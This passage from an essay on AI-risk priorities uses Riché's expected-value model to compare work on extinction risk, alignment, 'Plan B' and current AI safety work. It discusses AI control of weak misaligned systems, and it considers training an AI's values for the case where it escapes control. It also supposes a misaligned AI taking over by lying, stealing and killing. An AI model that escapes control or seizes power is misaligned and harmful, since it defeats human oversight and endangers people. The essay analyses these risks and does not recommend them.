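The fifth row is worth 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004. D averages over all catastrophes, including those where everything goes extinct and this work can't help. If takeovers make up half of the catastrophes, the work has to raise the average value of a takeover by 0.004 to raise D by 0.002.

One argument for this work is that hardly anyone is doing it. Forethought expects society to devote almost no resources to making a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future, even if the danger becomes obvious, because the people alive at the time wouldn't benefit. If so, early research may still find easy improvements. Riché suggests training a system from the start towards the values we would want it to have if it escaped control. Its developers could change those values later if it turned out to accept correction.

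One objection is that a takeover would show how little control the developers had, since they would have trained the system not to seize power and it would have done so anyway. A successful takeover is also more likely if the system is willing to lie, steal and kill. Davidson's distinction between accepting correction and having good values is a partial answer, since training could fail at the first and succeed at the second. The work could also draw researchers away from preventing takeovers, and a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in P would cancel the work's whole value.

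### Riché's four idealised interventions

Riché has estimated the relative value of four kinds of work, using a simple model of who will end up with the resources of space. A space-faring civilisation from Earth is worth 1 if it is aligned and 0 if it is misaligned. If none arises, other civilisations use the resources and create a value of C. The expected value is then:

U = S × a + (1 − S) × C

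S is the probability that a space-faring civilisation from Earth arises, and a is the probability that it is aligned if it does. If the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis is 75% correct, C is 75% of a. Riché assumes that our choices have no connection with those of the other civilisations, and so treats C as fixed when someone raises a.

Alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding in the optimistic scenario and a 1% chance in the pessimistic one. An aligned civilisation always spreads through space, and a misaligned AI does half the time. In the optimistic scenario, S is therefore 0.75, a is two thirds, and C is 0.5 if the hypothesis is 75% correct.

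Riché calculates how much U rises when the same small amount of effort goes into each kind of work. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 are usually harder to change, so the model multiplies the effect of changing a probability q by q(1 − q). For reducing nuclear and biological risk in the optimistic scenario, for example, the result is (0.67 − 0.5) × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.03. "Plan B" is work to stop a misaligned AI from spreading through space. The last row divides effort equally between S and a, which is how Riché models current AI safety work.

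| Intervention | Optimistic, hypothesis false | Optimistic, 75% correct | Pessimistic, hypothesis false | Pessimistic, 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing nuclear and biological risk (raises S) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Plan B | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Raising the chance of alignment given space settlement (a) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Current AI safety work (raises S and a) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

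Raising *a* comes first in every column. The hypothesis mainly affects the first two rows. If it is 75% correct, Plan B goes from worthless to about four times as valuable as preventing extinction, because Plan B leaves resources for other civilisations to use.

These figures depend heavily on the adjustment for probabilities near 0 or 1. In the pessimistic scenario with the hypothesis 75% correct, raising a is worth about five times as much as Plan B with the adjustment and about 67 times as much without it. The model also assumes equal effort instead of estimating what a year of research or a million dollars would achieve. And because it assigns zero value to every misaligned civilisation, it leaves out the benefit of making a takeover less bad, which the fifth row of the worksheet includes.

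In this model, S corresponds to P and a corresponds to K, so alignment research counts as trajectory work, but in the worksheet it raises P.

Riché also suggests that some safety work could do harm. AI control, which tries to keep misaligned systems from causing damage, works best against early, weak systems. Such a system might be able to destroy humanity but not to survive and settle space afterwards. Stopping it could allow a stronger misaligned AI to emerge later and spread through space. Riché thinks this probably doesn't make control work harmful overall. The argument matters only if other civilisations would use the resources in space well.

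### Where the two priorities diverge

Much of the work that prevents extinction also seems to improve the future if humanity survives. If companies and governments handle the arrival of superintelligence more cautiously, they may put more effort into alignment and slow down when necessary, which raises P. They may also guard better against coups and treat digital minds more carefully, which raises K. Helping officials understand advanced AI is good for both P and K.

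This agreement is a little suspicious. Forethought points out that when two qualities aren't perfectly correlated and there are many options, the best option for one is unlikely to be the best for their product. A broad aim such as "a wiser transition" hides the difference because it covers projects with very different effects. AI control looks especially promising to someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction, and less so to someone who cares mainly about trajectory. The reverse is true of research on digital sentience and AI rights. Work on asteroids and supervolcanoes is also much less appealing if preventing extinction is a lower priority.

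Pandemic work is harder to assess. Pandemics seem very unlikely to kill everyone without the help of AI, so their effect on K may matter more. A severe one might destroy liberal democratic institutions, or it might leave the survivors more cautious and more willing to cooperate. An evaluator who can't tell which is more likely could reasonably leave K unchanged and report a wide range.

The split is useful when a general programme to improve government understanding of AI has to decide whether its next hire should work on control or on digital minds. A funder deciding whether to support the programme at all hardly needs it.

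### A checklist for reporting a split

Other people can check a split only if they can see its inputs and assumptions. The right-hand column fills in the checklist for the state-run project:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The action, in enough detail to identify the version, and the baseline | One Western project under the United States government, with named safeguards, compared with several regulated companies |
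| What counts as a catastrophe, and by when | Extinction or AI takeover by 2100; a permanent dictatorship counts as survival |
| The scale, and whether changes are absolute or relative | Extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1; changes are absolute |
| P, K and D, with and without the action | P rises from 0.80 to 0.83, K falls from 0.100 to 0.095, D stays at 0 |
| Each part, the total, the order used and the interaction term | +0.003 and −0.00415, total −0.00115; published order; interaction −0.00015 |
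| Which worlds the action saves, and how long its effects last | Saved worlds are as good as existing survivors; the fall in K is permanent |
| Where each input comes from, with a range | P_b and K_b are Forethought's illustrative figures; the rest are invented, so no range |
| The input most likely to change the decision, and its turning point | The project does good if K falls by less than 0.0036 |
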